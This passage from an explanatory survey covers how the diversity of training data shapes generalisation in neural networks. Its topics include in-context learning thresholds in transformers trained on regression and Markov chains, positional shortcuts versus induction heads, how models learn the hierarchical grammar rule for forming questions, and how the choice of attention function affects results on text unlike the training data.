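In every case, including images from the test domain improved accuracy more than including other domains did, though for sketches and clip art the other domains accounted for over two-fifths of the total improvement. There was also no sign that a few examples would be enough. As the researchers added more images of the test classes, accuracy rose roughly in proportion, except for doodles, where the first images helped most.

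The two effects are harder to separate in larger collections. When Kempf's group replaced ImageNet-Captions with CC12M, a web collection of roughly 10 million images, the model supposedly trained only on photographs already scored 48.3% on sketches. Adding other domains raised this by only 2.9 points. CC12M already contains many sketches and clip art, so the model had much less to gain from related styles. Testing only this collection could have made domain diversity seem unimportant.

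The strongest evidence on unseen domains comes from much smaller training sets than the strongest evidence on coverage, which used tens of millions of images. Kempf's group suggest a larger version of their experiment with LAION-Natural as the base, which would show whether clip art and paintings still help with unseen sketches at that scale. They lacked the computing power to run it.

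## How many tasks a transformer must see to solve new ones

Researchers cannot count the kinds of image in a web collection, so they can measure the diversity of CLIP's training data only roughly. In small artificial problems, they can set the number of training tasks exactly and calculate the best possible answers to compare with the model's. The most studied problem of this sort tests in-context learning, which means solving a task from examples in the prompt without changing the model's weights.

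Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, trained transformers on linear regression. Each prompt is a sequence of pairs (x, y), where x is a list of eight random numbers and

y = w·x + noise.

Here w is a hidden list of eight numbers, w·x is the sum of the products of matching entries, and the noise has variance 0.25. Each prompt has up to 16 pairs, all with the same w. The transformer has to predict each y from its x and the earlier pairs.

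Each w counts as one task. Before training, Raventós and colleagues drew M tasks from a normal distribution. Every training prompt used one of these tasks, with new values of x and new noise. The researchers then tested the transformer on new tasks from the same distribution. M measures the diversity of the training data, and the number of prompts measures its amount.

### Two ideal estimators

The lowest possible training loss comes from a Bayesian estimator that assumes w is one of the M training tasks. Its estimate ŵ is an average of those tasks, with more weight on the ones that fit the prompt:

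ŵ = Σ pᵢwᵢ, with pᵢ proportional to exp(−Σ(yⱼ − wᵢ·xⱼ)² / 2σ²),

where wᵢ is the i-th training task, σ² is the noise variance, and the sum inside the exponential runs over the pairs in the prompt. This is a memorising estimator, because it needs a stored copy of every training task.

For tasks drawn from the whole normal distribution, the best estimator is ridge regression:

ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀy,

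where the rows of X are the x values in the prompt, y is the list of answers, and I is the identity matrix. Ridge regression needs no list of tasks. The σ² term pulls its estimate towards zero when the prompt contains few examples.

Suppose that w is a single number and that the only training tasks are w = +1 and w = −1, with noise variance 0.25. A prompt comes from a new task, w = 0.5, and its first example is x = 1, y = 0.5. The error in predicting y is 0.5 under w = +1 and 1.5 under w = −1, so the memorising estimator gives +1 about 55 times as much weight and estimates w as 0.96. The ridge estimate in one dimension is Σxy / (Σx² + 0.25), which here is 0.5/1.25 = 0.40.

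| Prompt | True w | Memorising estimator | Ridge regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| One example from the new task (x = 1, y = 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.96 | 0.40 |
| Ten such examples | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.49 |
| One example from a training task (x = 1, y = 1) | 1 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

On the new task, more examples bring the ridge estimate closer to the truth but make the memorising estimator settle more firmly on a wrong answer. The memorising estimator is better on training tasks, which are the only tasks that affect the training loss.

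### The task diversity threshold

The main model was an eight-layer GPT-2-style transformer trained on 128 million prompts. When trained on up to about 64 tasks, it performed like the memorising estimator, doing very well on training tasks and badly on new ones. With more tasks, its performance approached and eventually matched that of ridge regression.

A gradual change of this kind does not establish a threshold. To look for one, Raventós and colleagues kept the number of tasks fixed and gave the transformer two or four times as many prompts per training step. With up to 2¹⁴ tasks (16,384), the extra prompts made the transformer memorise the tasks better, and its predictions moved away from those of ridge regression. With 2¹⁵ tasks (32,768) or more, the extra prompts moved its predictions closer to those of ridge regression, on new tasks as well as old ones. The task diversity threshold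 therefore lies between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵ tasks. Doubling the number of training steps instead gave the same threshold.

More data per task thus makes the transformer worse at new tasks when the number of training tasks is below the threshold, and better when it is above. Researchers who measured only the size of the training set could have concluded either that more data helps or that it hurts.

The threshold grew roughly in proportion to the dimension of the problem, from about 2¹⁴ tasks in eight dimensions to 2¹⁵ in sixteen and 2¹⁶ in thirty-two. This is slow compared with the volume of possible tasks, which grows exponentially with dimension. With about a million training tasks, the transformer stayed close to ridge regression in all three cases, while the memorising estimator got further from ridge regression as the dimension increased. So the transformer did not succeed simply because its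 training tasks had filled the space of possible tasks.

The threshold also depended on the model and how it was trained. Stronger weight decay lowered the threshold but made the predictions less accurate. A smaller model with four layers had a threshold between 2¹¹ and 2¹² tasks, and adding layers or widening its embeddings raised it. Widening the embeddings did not change the main model's threshold.

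### A better fit that the transformer does not learn

Adding blue squares ruled out the colour shortcut in the earlier example, but adding regression tasks does not rule out the memorising estimator. That estimator has the lowest achievable training loss for any number of training tasks, yet above the threshold the transformer learns a solution with a higher training loss. Explaining this requires some property of the learner as well as greater diversity, because a learner that fully minimised its training loss would memorise the tasks whether there were 64 or 32,768.

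Raventós and colleagues suggest that implicit regularisation has an effect like that of weight decay, which lowers the threshold. But the learner's bias isn't enough either, because the same transformer memorises when it is trained on few tasks. When the researchers drew the tasks from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a normal one, a different estimator became the best for new tasks. With enough training tasks the transformer learned that estimator, so ridge regression isn't simply its default.

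*In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (2026) compares a kernel learner, which uses fixed features, with a feature learner, which adapts its features to the data. Both had 1.2 million training prompts, divided among 24 to 192 tasks. Training on more tasks narrowed the gap in performance between training tasks and new ones for both learners. The kernel learner improved on new tasks but became less accurate on the training tasks, while the feature learner mainly improved on new tasks.

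### Tasks from outside the training range

The new tasks in Raventós's test came from the same normal distribution as the training tasks, so with enough training tasks, most new ones are surrounded by tasks the model has seen. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) instead left a whole region of tasks out of training.

Goddard and colleagues defined each task by a list w of ten numbers whose squares sum to 1, so every task is a point on a sphere in ten dimensions. The training tasks came from a cap, which is the set of all points within a chosen angle of one pole. A 90-degree cap covers half the sphere, and a 180-degree cap covers all of it. They trained twelve transformers on caps from 15 to 180 degrees. Each prompt had a newly drawn task and 50 examples. They then tested each transformer on narrow bands of tasks at every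 distance from the pole.

Transformers trained on caps smaller than about 120 degrees did well inside the cap and worse outside it. Those trained on larger caps had low error everywhere on the sphere, even for tasks 175 degrees from the pole. Adding noise with variance 0.25 to the answers moved the transition to about 135 degrees.

A Bayesian estimator that assumes the task lies in the cap cannot solve tasks far outside it. If the cap is 120 degrees and the new task is 175 degrees from the pole, the closest task in the cap is 55 degrees away, and using it gives an average squared error of about 0.85. As in Raventós's experiment, the transformer generalises because it does not learn the best estimator for its training tasks. Transformers trained on caps as small as 45 degrees had some success on tasks outside them.

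In ten dimensions, most of a sphere's surface lies near its equator, so training on a 120-degree cap covers about 94% of all tasks, compared with 75% in three dimensions. Goddard and colleagues found the transition at about 120 degrees in both cases, so the share of tasks covered does not seem to determine where it occurs. The angle was also the same in transformers with two, three and ten layers. But it was about 135 degrees for a classification task, and either 60 or 135 degrees for a non-linear regression task, depending on how the researchers sampled the parameters.

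The spread of training tasks and their number are different kinds of diversity. Goddard and colleagues varied both in another 480 models, using the same twelve caps and between 4 and 2,048 training tasks.

| Training tasks | New tasks inside the cap | New tasks outside the cap |
|---|---|---|
| Few | high error | high error |
| Many, from a narrow cap | low error | high error |
| Many, from a wide cap | low error | low error |

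Training on many similar tasks therefore helps the transformer solve more tasks of the same sort, but it needs widely spread training tasks to handle the rest of the sphere. Specialising did help when the prompt contained few examples, as transformers trained on narrow caps were then more accurate inside those caps than ordinary least squares, the standard general method.

Goddard and colleagues also describe other researchers' experiments in which transformers handled some changes badly, including a new distribution of x values, a new kind of function, and tasks at right angles to all the training tasks. The last failure resembles Abbe's result for inputs that never vary in training, since the training tasks contain no information about the new tasks' directions. Even a narrow cap contains tasks that vary in all ten directions, which may make it easier to generalise from.

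Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning*, define diversity using directions of this kind. They treat the training tasks as a mixture of groups, each occupying a few directions, and count the directions that the groups do not share. For transformers with linear attention, a simplified version of the usual mechanism, they prove that more diversity in this sense improves generalisation and speeds up training. They use the result to explain why in-context learning appears to generalise out of distribution.

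### Tasks that are not equally common

A plain count of tasks can also mislead when some tasks are much more common than others. In *Counterfactual reasoning* (2025), Miller, Schölkopf and Guo measure diversity by the effective support size, which is

exp(−Σ p log p),

where p is the probability of each task and the sum runs over all tasks. Four equally common tasks have an effective support size of 4. If one of them makes up 97% of the data and the others 1% each, the size falls to about 1.2, because the data are nearly all of one kind.

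Miller and colleagues trained transformers on a harder form of regression. Each prompt contains (x, y) pairs generated by y = βx + u, where u is noise that differs from pair to pair. The transformer has to predict what y would have been in one of these pairs if its x had been different. To do this, it has to estimate β from all the pairs, work out the noise in the chosen pair, and add that same noise to its prediction for the new x. If β is 2 and the pair is (3, 7), the noise is 1, so changing x to 5 gives 11.

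The error fell as the effective support size of the training data increased, both when the training and test tasks had the same distribution and when the training tasks were normally distributed and the test tasks uniformly distributed. TheGaussian-to-uniform change is only a mild shift. The architecture also mattered, because a version of the transformer without attention layers did no better than a constant guess.

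Effective support size does not account for how similar the tasks are. A thousand equally common tasks have an effective support size of 1,000 whether they come from a narrow cap or from the whole sphere, but Goddard's results show that these training sets can lead to very different behaviour on new tasks.

### Copying by content or by position

In the regression experiments, the memorising method had a lower training loss than the general one. *From Shortcut to Induction Head* (Kawata, Song and colleagues, 2025) studies a case in which two methods fit the training data equally well. Each sequence contains a special trigger token twice, and the correct answer after the second trigger is the token that followed the first.

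In training, the number of filler tokens before the first trigger always equals the number between the answer and the second trigger. If this number is ℓ, the second trigger is at position T = 2ℓ + 3 and the answer is at position (T + 1)/2. A transformer can therefore learn either of two methods. One is an induction head, an attention mechanism that finds the earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token after it. The other is a positional shortcut that copies the token at position (T + 1)/2 without using the earlier trigger.

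With ℓ = 3, for example, the triggers are at positions 4 and 9, and the answer is at position 5. Suppose a test sequence has one filler token before the first trigger and five before the second. The second trigger is still at position 9, but the answer is now at position 3. The induction head still copies the answer, while the shortcut copies a filler token from position 5.

The shortcut still works when training covers many values of ℓ, because (T + 1)/2 is the right position for all of them. But training on many values weakens the shortcut in the transformer that Kawata and colleagues analyse. To use the shortcut, that transformer has to learn a separate link for each length, such as from position 9 to position 5 and from 11 to 6. Sequences of a given length strengthen only the link for that length, while sequences of every length strengthen the link from a trigger to the token after it.

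Their theorem makes this comparison exact. If q(ℓ) is the probability of each distance in training, they define the max-sum ratio as

R = max [q(ℓ)/ℓ] / Σ [q(ℓ)/ℓ].

R is roughly the strength of the strongest positional link divided by the strength of the trigger link. The trained transformer is right on every pair of distances that fits within the maximum length if R is below a lower bound, and fails on some of them if R is above an upper bound. Both bounds are of order one over the number of different triggers. More triggers make the general method harder to learn, because each trigger needs its own link and receives only a share of the training examples.

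With a single distance, R is 1. With the six distances from 3 to 8, all equally common, it falls to 0.27. The six from 13 to 18 give 0.20, because longer distances have more equal weights in the formula. Kawata and colleagues also calculate which mixture of distances satisfies R ≤ 1/(number of triggers) with the least computation per sequence. The probability of each distance should be proportional to its length, up to a distance equal to the number of triggers. For four triggers, this means distances of 1, 2, 3 and 4 with probabilities of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%.

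The theorem covers a one-layer transformer trained with one large step on each of its two weight matrices. The input at each position already includes the previous token, which a normal transformer would need another layer to retrieve. In experiments with an ordinary three-layer transformer, a wider range of distances again improved accuracy on sequences with unequal gaps and reduced the errors typical of the shortcut, though the transition was less sharp.

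The effect also depends on how the transformer represents position. In the theorem, every position has its own code, so what the transformer learns about position 9 does not help it at position 11. A learner that could represent (T + 1)/2 as a simple formula might keep using the shortcut no matter how many distances it saw. Kawata and colleagues leave other ways of representing position to future work.

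### Capacity, speed and complexity

One explanation of the regression threshold is limited capacity, since a transformer cannot memorise more tasks than its weights can store. The smaller model's lower threshold supports this. Raventós and colleagues tested a simple version of the idea, in which the transformer stores each task imprecisely. They replaced every stored task in the memorising estimator with a range of nearby tasks and chose the width of the range that worked best on new tasks. The transformer still did better than this estimator. Limited capacity also does not explain why a transformer that cannot memorise should learn the best general method, when many other methods also fit the training data imperfectly.

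In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) found evidence for two separate thresholds with different causes. They trained two-layer transformers on Markov chains, which are random sequences where the probability of each state depends only on the state before it. Each chain had ten states and its own table of probabilities, and they measured diversity by the number of chains. The memorising method identifies which training chain produced the prompt and retrieves its table. The general method uses an induction head to count which states have followed the current one in the prompt.

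Gibson and colleagues attribute the first threshold, at about 94 chains, to competition between parts of the network. Whichever part predicts better early in training gets more influence over the output, and the other then receives weaker training signals. The general method takes about the same time to form regardless of the number of chains, while memorising presumably takes longer with more chains. Each of 64 runs with 94 chains, differing only in random seed, either learned the general method early or did not learn it within 50,000 steps.

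They tested this explanation by changing how quickly the network memorises and how quickly it learns the general method. Slowing only the part of the network that learns the general method roughly doubled the threshold. Telling the network which chain had produced each sequence, which makes memorising faster, raised the threshold about tenfold. The first change did not alter the architecture or the data, so it is strong evidence that training dynamics help determine how much diversity a transformer needs.

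Winning the race did not make the general method permanent. With more than 94 chains but fewer than about 7,000, the transformer learned the general method and, with enough further training, replaced it with memorising. Gibson and colleagues estimated the second threshold from how long this took. The time grew in proportion to

1 / (7,000 − K)²,

where K is the number of chains, so increasing K from 3,500 to 5,250 makes it four times as long. They suggest that above 7,000 chains the network lacks the capacity to memorise and keeps the general method indefinitely. Raventós's threshold is closer in kind to this second one, since both mark the point at which further training stops making the transformer worse at new tasks.

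Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, explain the switch as a trade-off between training loss and complexity. The general method is simple, while the memorising method has to store every task but eventually fits the training data better. They express the logarithm of the odds that a transformer memorises, after N training steps on D tasks, as

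γN^(1−α) ΔL(D) − C(D),

where ΔL is the memorising method's advantage in training loss and C is the penalty for its extra complexity. They estimated complexity from the size of compressed computer code and data for each method. The remaining quantities, α, γ and a third number that determines how steeply the penalty rises with complexity, they fitted to the transformer's behaviour.

Early in training N is small, so the complexity penalty dominates and the transformer generalises. As N increases, the loss term can overtake it. The switch occurs after

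N* = [C(D) / γΔL(D)]^(1/(1−α))

steps. More tasks delay it in two ways, because they increase the complexity of memorising and reduce its advantage in loss. If α were 0.5, for example, doubling C and halving ΔL would make the switch take sixteen times as long.

With only three fitted numbers per setting, the formula closely predicted the transformers' answers in regression, classification and a task about drawing coloured balls from urns. These predictions were for the training tasks, so their accuracy does not show that the formula predicts performance on new ones. The measure of complexity failed in three classification settings until the researchers multiplied the size of the general method's code by five.

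Wurgaft and colleagues found that transformers with wider internal layers memorised more, and that the fitted penalty for complexity fell as width increased. This is hard to reconcile with Wilson's view that larger networks are often more strongly biased towards simple solutions. The relationship may depend on the task, or on whether memorising lowers the training loss, as it does here.

### Whether the general method lasts

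Raventós and colleagues tested whether their transformers had not trained long enough to memorise. They trained the smaller model for two million steps, four times as long as before, and the threshold did not change. Below about 1,000 tasks, the number of training steps the transformer took to get closest to ridge regression grew roughly with the square root of the number of tasks. Above the threshold, the transformer kept getting closer to ridge regression until training ended.

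*Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) finds a similar contrast in a simplified mathematical model. The training loss falls with both 10 and 100 training tasks, but during training the loss on new tasks rises with 10 and falls steadily with 100.

Wurgaft and colleagues dispute the claim that transformers above the threshold only move towards the general method. They measured how far the transformer's predictions were from those of each ideal method. With 256 or 512 tasks, the transformer moved closer to both over 100,000 training steps, but it approached the memorising method faster. As a hypothetical example, if the two methods' predictions are 1 unit apart, the transformer's distance from the general method might fall from 0.20 to 0.18 while its distance from the memorising method falls from 0.90 to 0.82, a drop four times as large.

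This shows that getting closer to ridge regression doesn't prove that the general method will last. It doesn't show that the transformer will eventually memorise, though Wurgaft and colleagues infer this from the trend. Their formula allows the switch to memorising to take arbitrarily long when there are so many tasks that the two methods give nearly the same answers. No finite experiment can settle whether a transformer would keep the general method forever, but with enough tasks the method lasted through all the training that Raventós and colleagues could run.

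The numbers themselves do not carry over to language models. Raventós and colleagues note that it is unclear how to divide a large body of text into tasks, so researchers cannot yet say whether a language model's training data lie above or below such a threshold.

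## How a language model chooses between two grammar rules

When researchers generate training text from a small artificial grammar, they can decide exactly which structures a model sees. They can make every training example fit two grammar rules, then test the model on sentences where the rules give different results.

The best-known test of this kind is question formation, where a model must turn a statement into a yes-or-no question. *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* (Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024) gives the example "My walrus does move the dogs that do wait", which becomes "Does my walrus move the dogs that do wait?" A model could get this right with either the linear rule, which moves the first auxiliary verb (a helping verb such as "does") to the front, or the hierarchical rule, which moves the main verb's auxiliary. Both rules move "does" here, but they move different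 auxiliaries when a clause comes between the subject and its verb.

| Rule | Question formed from "My walrus who doesn't sing does move" |
|---|---|
| Linear | Doesn't my walrus who sing does move? |
| Hierarchical | Does my walrus who doesn't sing move? |

English follows the hierarchical rule. To apply it, a model has to identify the main verb, which depends on how the phrases nest inside one another. Linguists draw this nesting as a syntax tree.

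All the training questions fit both rules, and the OOD test contains only sentences on which the rules disagree. Researchers usually check just the first word of the model's question. A model that follows the hierarchical rule scores 100%, one that follows the linear rule scores 0%, and one that picks at random among "do", "does", "don't" and "doesn't" scores about 25%. In the standard dataset, half of the 100,000 training examples are questions, and in the other half the model only has to repeat a statement. Some of the repeated statements have the same structure as the test sentences, but the model never sees that structure turned into a question during training.

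In a companion task, tense inflection, the model must put a past-tense sentence into the present. In "My zebra by the yaks swam", the verb should become "swims", because the subject is "zebra". The linear rule makes the verb agree with the nearest noun, "yaks", and gives "swim".

Linguists studied question formation long before they could test networks on it. Noam Chomsky argued that children must have an innate bias towards the hierarchical rule, because they all learn it despite rarely hearing sentences that distinguish the two rules. Researchers use experiments with networks to investigate where such a bias could come from.

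### Built-in trees and pretraining

In *Does syntax need to grow on trees?*, McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020) varied the architecture of recurrent networks, which read a sentence one word at a time and update a stored summary after each word. They trained more than 3,500 models, with 100 random seeds for each design. The table gives the median OOD accuracy of five designs built from the same recurrent unit, the GRU.

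| Network | Question formation | Tense inflection |
|---|---|---|
| Reads words in order | 1% | 4% |
| Reads words in order, with one type of attention | 78% | 0% |
| Reads words in order, with the syntax tree marked by brackets | 35% | 0% |
| Built around incorrect trees | 5% | 7% |
| Built around the correct syntax trees | 99% | 94% |

The network with attention did well on questions but followed the linear rule on tense, so its success did not come from a general bias toward hierarchical rules. Only the network whose computation followed each sentence's correct syntax tree learned the hierarchical rule on both tasks. The tree structure gave this network a bias that clear data could override, since it learned to apply the linear rule perfectly when McCoy and colleagues trained it on questions that fit only that rule.

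Details with no apparent connection to grammar also affected the results. An LSTM, another common recurrent unit, scored 5% on question formation with the same type of attention. Limiting the range of the values it stores raised its score to 43%. McCoy and colleagues suggest that unlimited values make it easier for a network to count words, and therefore to follow a rule based on word order.

*Transformers Generalize Linearly* (2021) found that transformers trained only on these tasks strongly favoured the linear rule. It attributed the success of large transformers on other tests of syntax mainly to their massive training sets.

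Mueller, Frank and colleagues (2022), in *Coloring the Blank Slate*, tested the effect of such training sets directly by fine-tuning four existing transformers, pretrained on ordinary text, on questions that fit both rules. On English questions, T5 scored 87% on the OOD test and BART scored 96%. Their multilingual versions, mT5 and mBART, scored 99% and 59%. A small transformer without pretraining scored 7%.

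Because the pretrained models were also much larger than the small transformer, Mueller and colleagues trained mT5 from random weights on the same questions. Its best accuracy was 50%, and it almost never produced a completely correct question, so size alone did not explain the result.

They also checked whether the pretraining text contained examples that would reveal the hierarchical rule. In a sample of 118 million English sentences from mT5's training data, they found 13 places where a statement with two auxiliaries stood next to the matching question. All 13 fitted the linear rule. From these frequencies, they estimated that mT5 had seen about two examples that would reveal the hierarchical rule among nearly four billion English sentences. mT5 had probably seen questions with the tested structure on their own, so the test partly overlapped with its training data. But it seems to have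 learned something more general about sentence structure from pretraining, which it then applied to an ambiguous task.

### Longer training and a broader loss

A transformer can learn the hierarchical rule without pretraining if it trains for long enough. Researchers often stop training when accuracy on new in-distribution examples stops improving. Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers*, trained for 300,000 steps, far past that point. At the usual stopping point, average out-of-distribution accuracy was below 40% on question formation and below 50% on tense inflection. By the end it was about 80%, and several runs were almost perfect.

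Murty and colleagues call this structural grokking, after "grokking", an earlier term for generalisation that appears long after a network has fitted its training data. Structural grokking makes early stopping a poor policy for OOD performance, because in-distribution accuracy doesn't show that the model's rule is still changing.

The number of layers also affected generalisation. With ten random seeds at each depth from two to ten layers, most runs at intermediate depths eventually passed 80%, while very shallow and very deep models rarely or never did. Some of the earlier failures came from transformers with one to three layers or with twelve. Murty and colleagues also measured how closely each network's internal computation resembled a tree. Networks of the depth that generalised best were the most tree-like, although nothing in the architecture required this.

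Ahuja and colleagues noticed that the successful transformers differed from the unsuccessful ones in their training objective. Murty's models were language models, which learn to predict every word of the statement and the question. Earlier studies used a sequence-to-sequence objective, which scores only the output. For the walrus sentence above, the language-modelling loss covers 21 tokens and the sequence-to-sequence loss covers only the last 10.

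They compared five training objectives on up to five grammar tasks, with five seeds each. Nearly every model reached close to 100% accuracy in distribution, but only language modelling gave high out-of-distribution accuracy on every task, averaging roughly 75% on question formation and tense inflection. A GRU, which is a recurrent network with no built-in tree structure, also learned the hierarchical rule for questions when trained as a language model, but not when trained with the sequence-to-sequence objective. This undermines McCoy's suggestion that human-like generalisation may require tree-structured networks.

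Language modelling is not strictly necessary, however. One alternative used the same kind of transformer but calculated the loss only on the question. With 12 layers it averaged 60%, and three of its five seeds scored 100%. Some versions matched language modelling on German questions and on turning active sentences into passive ones.

Ahuja and colleagues propose that predicting whole sentences favours the hierarchical rule because it is the simpler way to describe them, even though "move the first auxiliary" looks simpler by itself. They wrote two grammars for sentences like those in the tense task, one hierarchical and one linear, and compared them using

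P(G | D) ∝ P(D | G) P(G),

where P(D | G) measures how well grammar G fits the data D, and P(G) is higher for grammars with fewer parts. On a training set with 120 types of sentence, the linear grammar fitted slightly better, with a log-likelihood of −616 against −639. But it needed 63 rules where the hierarchical grammar needed 38, so its log-prior was −619 against −367. Overall the hierarchical grammar won by 229.

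With only 12 sentence types, the hierarchical grammar beat the linear grammar by just 17, and a cruder grammar that lets any part of speech follow any other beat them both. Consistent with this, transformers trained on 50,000 sentences of the 120 types followed the hierarchical rule, while those trained on the same number of sentences of the 12 types showed no preference between the two rules.

Diversity could explain this result, since the two sets had the same number of sentences but one had more kinds. The more diverse set also contained relative clauses ("who doesn't sing"), which the other lacked, so the experiment cannot show whether the number of kinds or the particular kinds mattered.

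### How many structures, and which ones

Qin and colleagues separated the effect of inductive bias from that of data diversity by varying the training sentences while keeping the transformers, language-modelling objective and training length much the same as Ahuja and Murty's. They trained models from 50 random seeds in each of their main conditions. In-distribution accuracy was perfect in both tasks for every mixture of sentences.

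They suspected centre-embedded sentences, in which a clause comes between the subject and its verb, as in "My walrus who doesn't sing does move". In a right-branching sentence, such as "My walrus does move the dogs that do wait", extra clauses come at the end. Each verb follows closely behind its subject, so a model can predict the verb's form from the word or two before it. In a centre-embedded sentence, the interrupting clause can vary in length, and the model has to keep track of two subjects and two verbs, which it can do efficiently with a tree.

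Qin and colleagues kept the questions the same and changed only the statements that the model had to repeat. None of the models trained from 50 random seeds learned the hierarchical rule when the statements included no centre-embedded sentences, but the models strongly favoured it when every statement was centre-embedded. The statements contain no information about how to form a question, so the models must have carried over a way of representing sentences from the repetition task to the question task.

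Tense inflection gave a similar result. Qin and colleagues varied the share of centre-embedded sentences from 5% to 95% while keeping the total number of sentences fixed. At 5%, most random seeds produced models that scored below chance on right-branching test sentences. By 50%, most produced models that succeeded on both kinds of sentence.

They then varied the diversity of the training data. Each training set had 50,000 questions and 50,000 centre-embedded statements, but the number of syntax trees the statements came from differed between sets. "My unicorn loves her rabbit" and "Your zebra eats some apples" share one tree, so a generator can produce thousands of different sentences without adding diversity in this sense. They counted a model as having committed to a general rule if its OOD accuracy was above 95% or below 5%.

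With fewer than 5 trees, training was stable but the models did not consistently follow one rule. With between about 5 and 20, OOD accuracy fluctuated during training. With 50 or more, the models reliably settled on the hierarchical rule. This pattern resembles the task diversity threshold in regression, although here the variety is in the statements the model repeats and the effect is on a different task.

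Qin and colleagues describe the models trained on the fewest trees as memorising, and they tested this by measuring how many changes it takes to turn each test sentence's tree into the nearest tree among the repeated statements. A model trained on a single tree applied the hierarchical rule to test sentences with that tree or a similar one, but on very different trees it scored about 25%, the same as guessing. With five training trees, accuracy no longer depended on how different the test sentence's tree was.

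In the next experiment, 99% of the statements were right-branching. Right-branching sentences vary little in structure, so Qin and colleagues varied the trees of the other 1%, the 500 centre-embedded statements. The same three stages appeared, but the models trained on the most diverse data settled on the linear rule.

| Diversity of syntax trees | All statements centre-embedded | 99% of statements right-branching |
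|---|---|---|
| Low | memorises structures | memorises structures |
| Intermediate | unstable | unstable |
| High | hierarchical rule | linear rule |

Diverse data made the models adopt a general rule in both columns, but in the right-hand column it was the wrong rule because right-branching sentences dominated. OOD accuracy was about 25% when Qin and colleagues removed the 1% of centre-embedded statements, and 0% when they included a varied 1%. Adding structures that appeared in the test made the model do worse than guessing because it then applied the linear rule consistently.

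In the example of the red squares and blue circles, adding a blue square removed the colour rule because the new example contradicted it. Diversity has a different effect in Qin's question-formation experiments, where every training question fits both rules at every level of diversity. More trees make memorising individual structures less useful, but they are never direct evidence against the linear rule. If the examples added to a dataset don't conflict with a shortcut, the model may therefore apply the shortcut more widely instead of abandoning it.

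### Opposite rules from identical data

Some training sets did not settle the matter. When Qin and colleagues mixed the two kinds of statement, for example with 10% right-branching and 90% centre-embedded, the result depended on the random seed. Some runs ended with the hierarchical rule, some with the linear rule, and some kept moving between high and low OOD accuracy. They measured this instability by the average change between successive checkpoints,

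(1/T) Σ |Aₜ − Aₜ₋₁|,

where Aₜ is OOD accuracy at checkpoint t, and T is the number of checkpoints. A run that alternated between 20% and 80% would score 0.6, while one that stayed at 0% would score zero. Across all the mixtures, the stable runs had OOD accuracy close to either 0% or 100%. Training loss and in-distribution accuracy gave no hint of the difference.

Ahuja and colleagues had found a likely source of the instability inside the network. They switched off some of a model's attention heads without changing its other weights. In a partly trained model with an OOD accuracy of 30%, one selection of heads scored 100% and another scored 0%. The model therefore contained both rules, and both remained available for most of training, even as the whole model moved towards the hierarchical rule. They used 100 sentences from the OOD test to choose the heads, but the same procedure failed on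 untrained networks, so it probably did not create the rules. When they added to the training set 10,000 questions that fit only the hierarchical rule, they could no longer find any selection of heads that followed the linear rule.

The variation between seeds contradicts James Betker's claim that the dataset alone determines a model's behaviour. Qin's models had the same training examples, architecture and objective, yet some learned one rule and others learned the opposite rule. The data changed how likely a model was to learn each rule. With a one-sided and diverse training set, the probability of one rule came close to 100%, so the data alone explains those cases well. With a mixed training set, the models could average 50% OOD accuracy even if no stable model scored near 50%.

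The order of the examples varied along with the initial weights, and one could count that order as a property of the data. Qin's experiments do not separate the two effects. Qin and colleagues cite earlier work on fine-tuned language models, in which Jesse Dodge and others found that order and initial weights contributed about equally to differences in performance on new data.

The architecture and training objective also affect which rule a model learns. Qin and colleagues chose a type of transformer and an objective that earlier studies had already found to favour the hierarchical rule. Their models needed centre-embedded sentences to learn that rule, but such sentences are not enough for every learner. Ahuja's sequence-to-sequence models failed to learn it from the standard question-formation dataset, even though that dataset includes many centre-embedded statements. *Bearing Syntactic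 Fruit with Stack-Augmented Neural Networks* (2025) reports that transformers with a built-in stack, a form of memory suited to nested structures, had a much stronger hierarchical bias than standard ones, especially on question formation. The benefit varied between tasks, and the paper suggests that these networks are also sensitive to their data.

Qin and colleagues caution that their findings may not carry over to larger models or to training on many tasks at once. Their vocabulary had 72 words, and a simple grammar generated every sentence. Ordinary text contains far more structures and many other clues to how sentences work, so the boundaries at 5 and 50 trees do not apply directly to a commercial language model. The more useful result is that diversity and the choice of rule can vary separately, which would have been very hard to show with a large web corpus.

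### Changing only the attention function

*Attention Function as an Intrinsic Inductive Bias* compared GPT-2-style models with different numbers of sigmoid attention heads. These models were closer to ordinary language models, and they were trained on OpenWebText, a general collection of web pages. Their remaining heads used the usual softmax function. A softmax head divides a fixed amount of attention among the earlier words, so attending more to one word means attending less to others. A sigmoid head sets the amount of attention for each word separately.

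The table compares the designs at the two extremes by perplexity, which is the exponential of the average loss per token. A lower perplexity means the model predicts text better.

| Text | All softmax | All sigmoid |
|---|---|---|
| New text from OpenWebText | 21.26 | 21.79 |
| News | 24.47 | 24.81 |
| Tweets | 133.65 | 152.92 |
| Computer code | 14.40 | 11.67 |
| Biomedical papers | 64.29 | 47.24 |
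| Papers from arXiv | 104.98 | 76.86 |

The choice of function changed perplexity by 2.5% in distribution and by 27% on the arXiv papers. Perplexity exaggerates differences when predictions are poor, but the gap in loss was also about 13 times as large on the arXiv papers, roughly 0.31 against 0.025. On news, however, the difference was smaller than in distribution. Softmax generally did better on short, informal writing and sigmoid on long, technical documents. The researchers suggest this is because a few words carry most of the relevant information in a tweet, while in a technical paper it is spread over many. They arrived at this explanation after seeing the results, and two of the 15 kinds of text do not fit it well.

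The study provides limited evidence because it covers only one model size, one training collection and one pair of functions, with five seeds for each design. On some kinds of text, such as legal documents, the seeds varied too much for a clear comparison. The averages for legal documents were 13.49 and 11.69, with standard deviations of 1.36 and 2.00. A general web collection also probably includes some news and technical writing, so the shifted texts were not entirely new to the models. The differences on scientific papers are much larger than the variation between seeds. They are good evidence that a choice of architecture can seem almost irrelevant in distribution and still matter elsewhere, but they do not show how much it matters in a model a thousand times larger.

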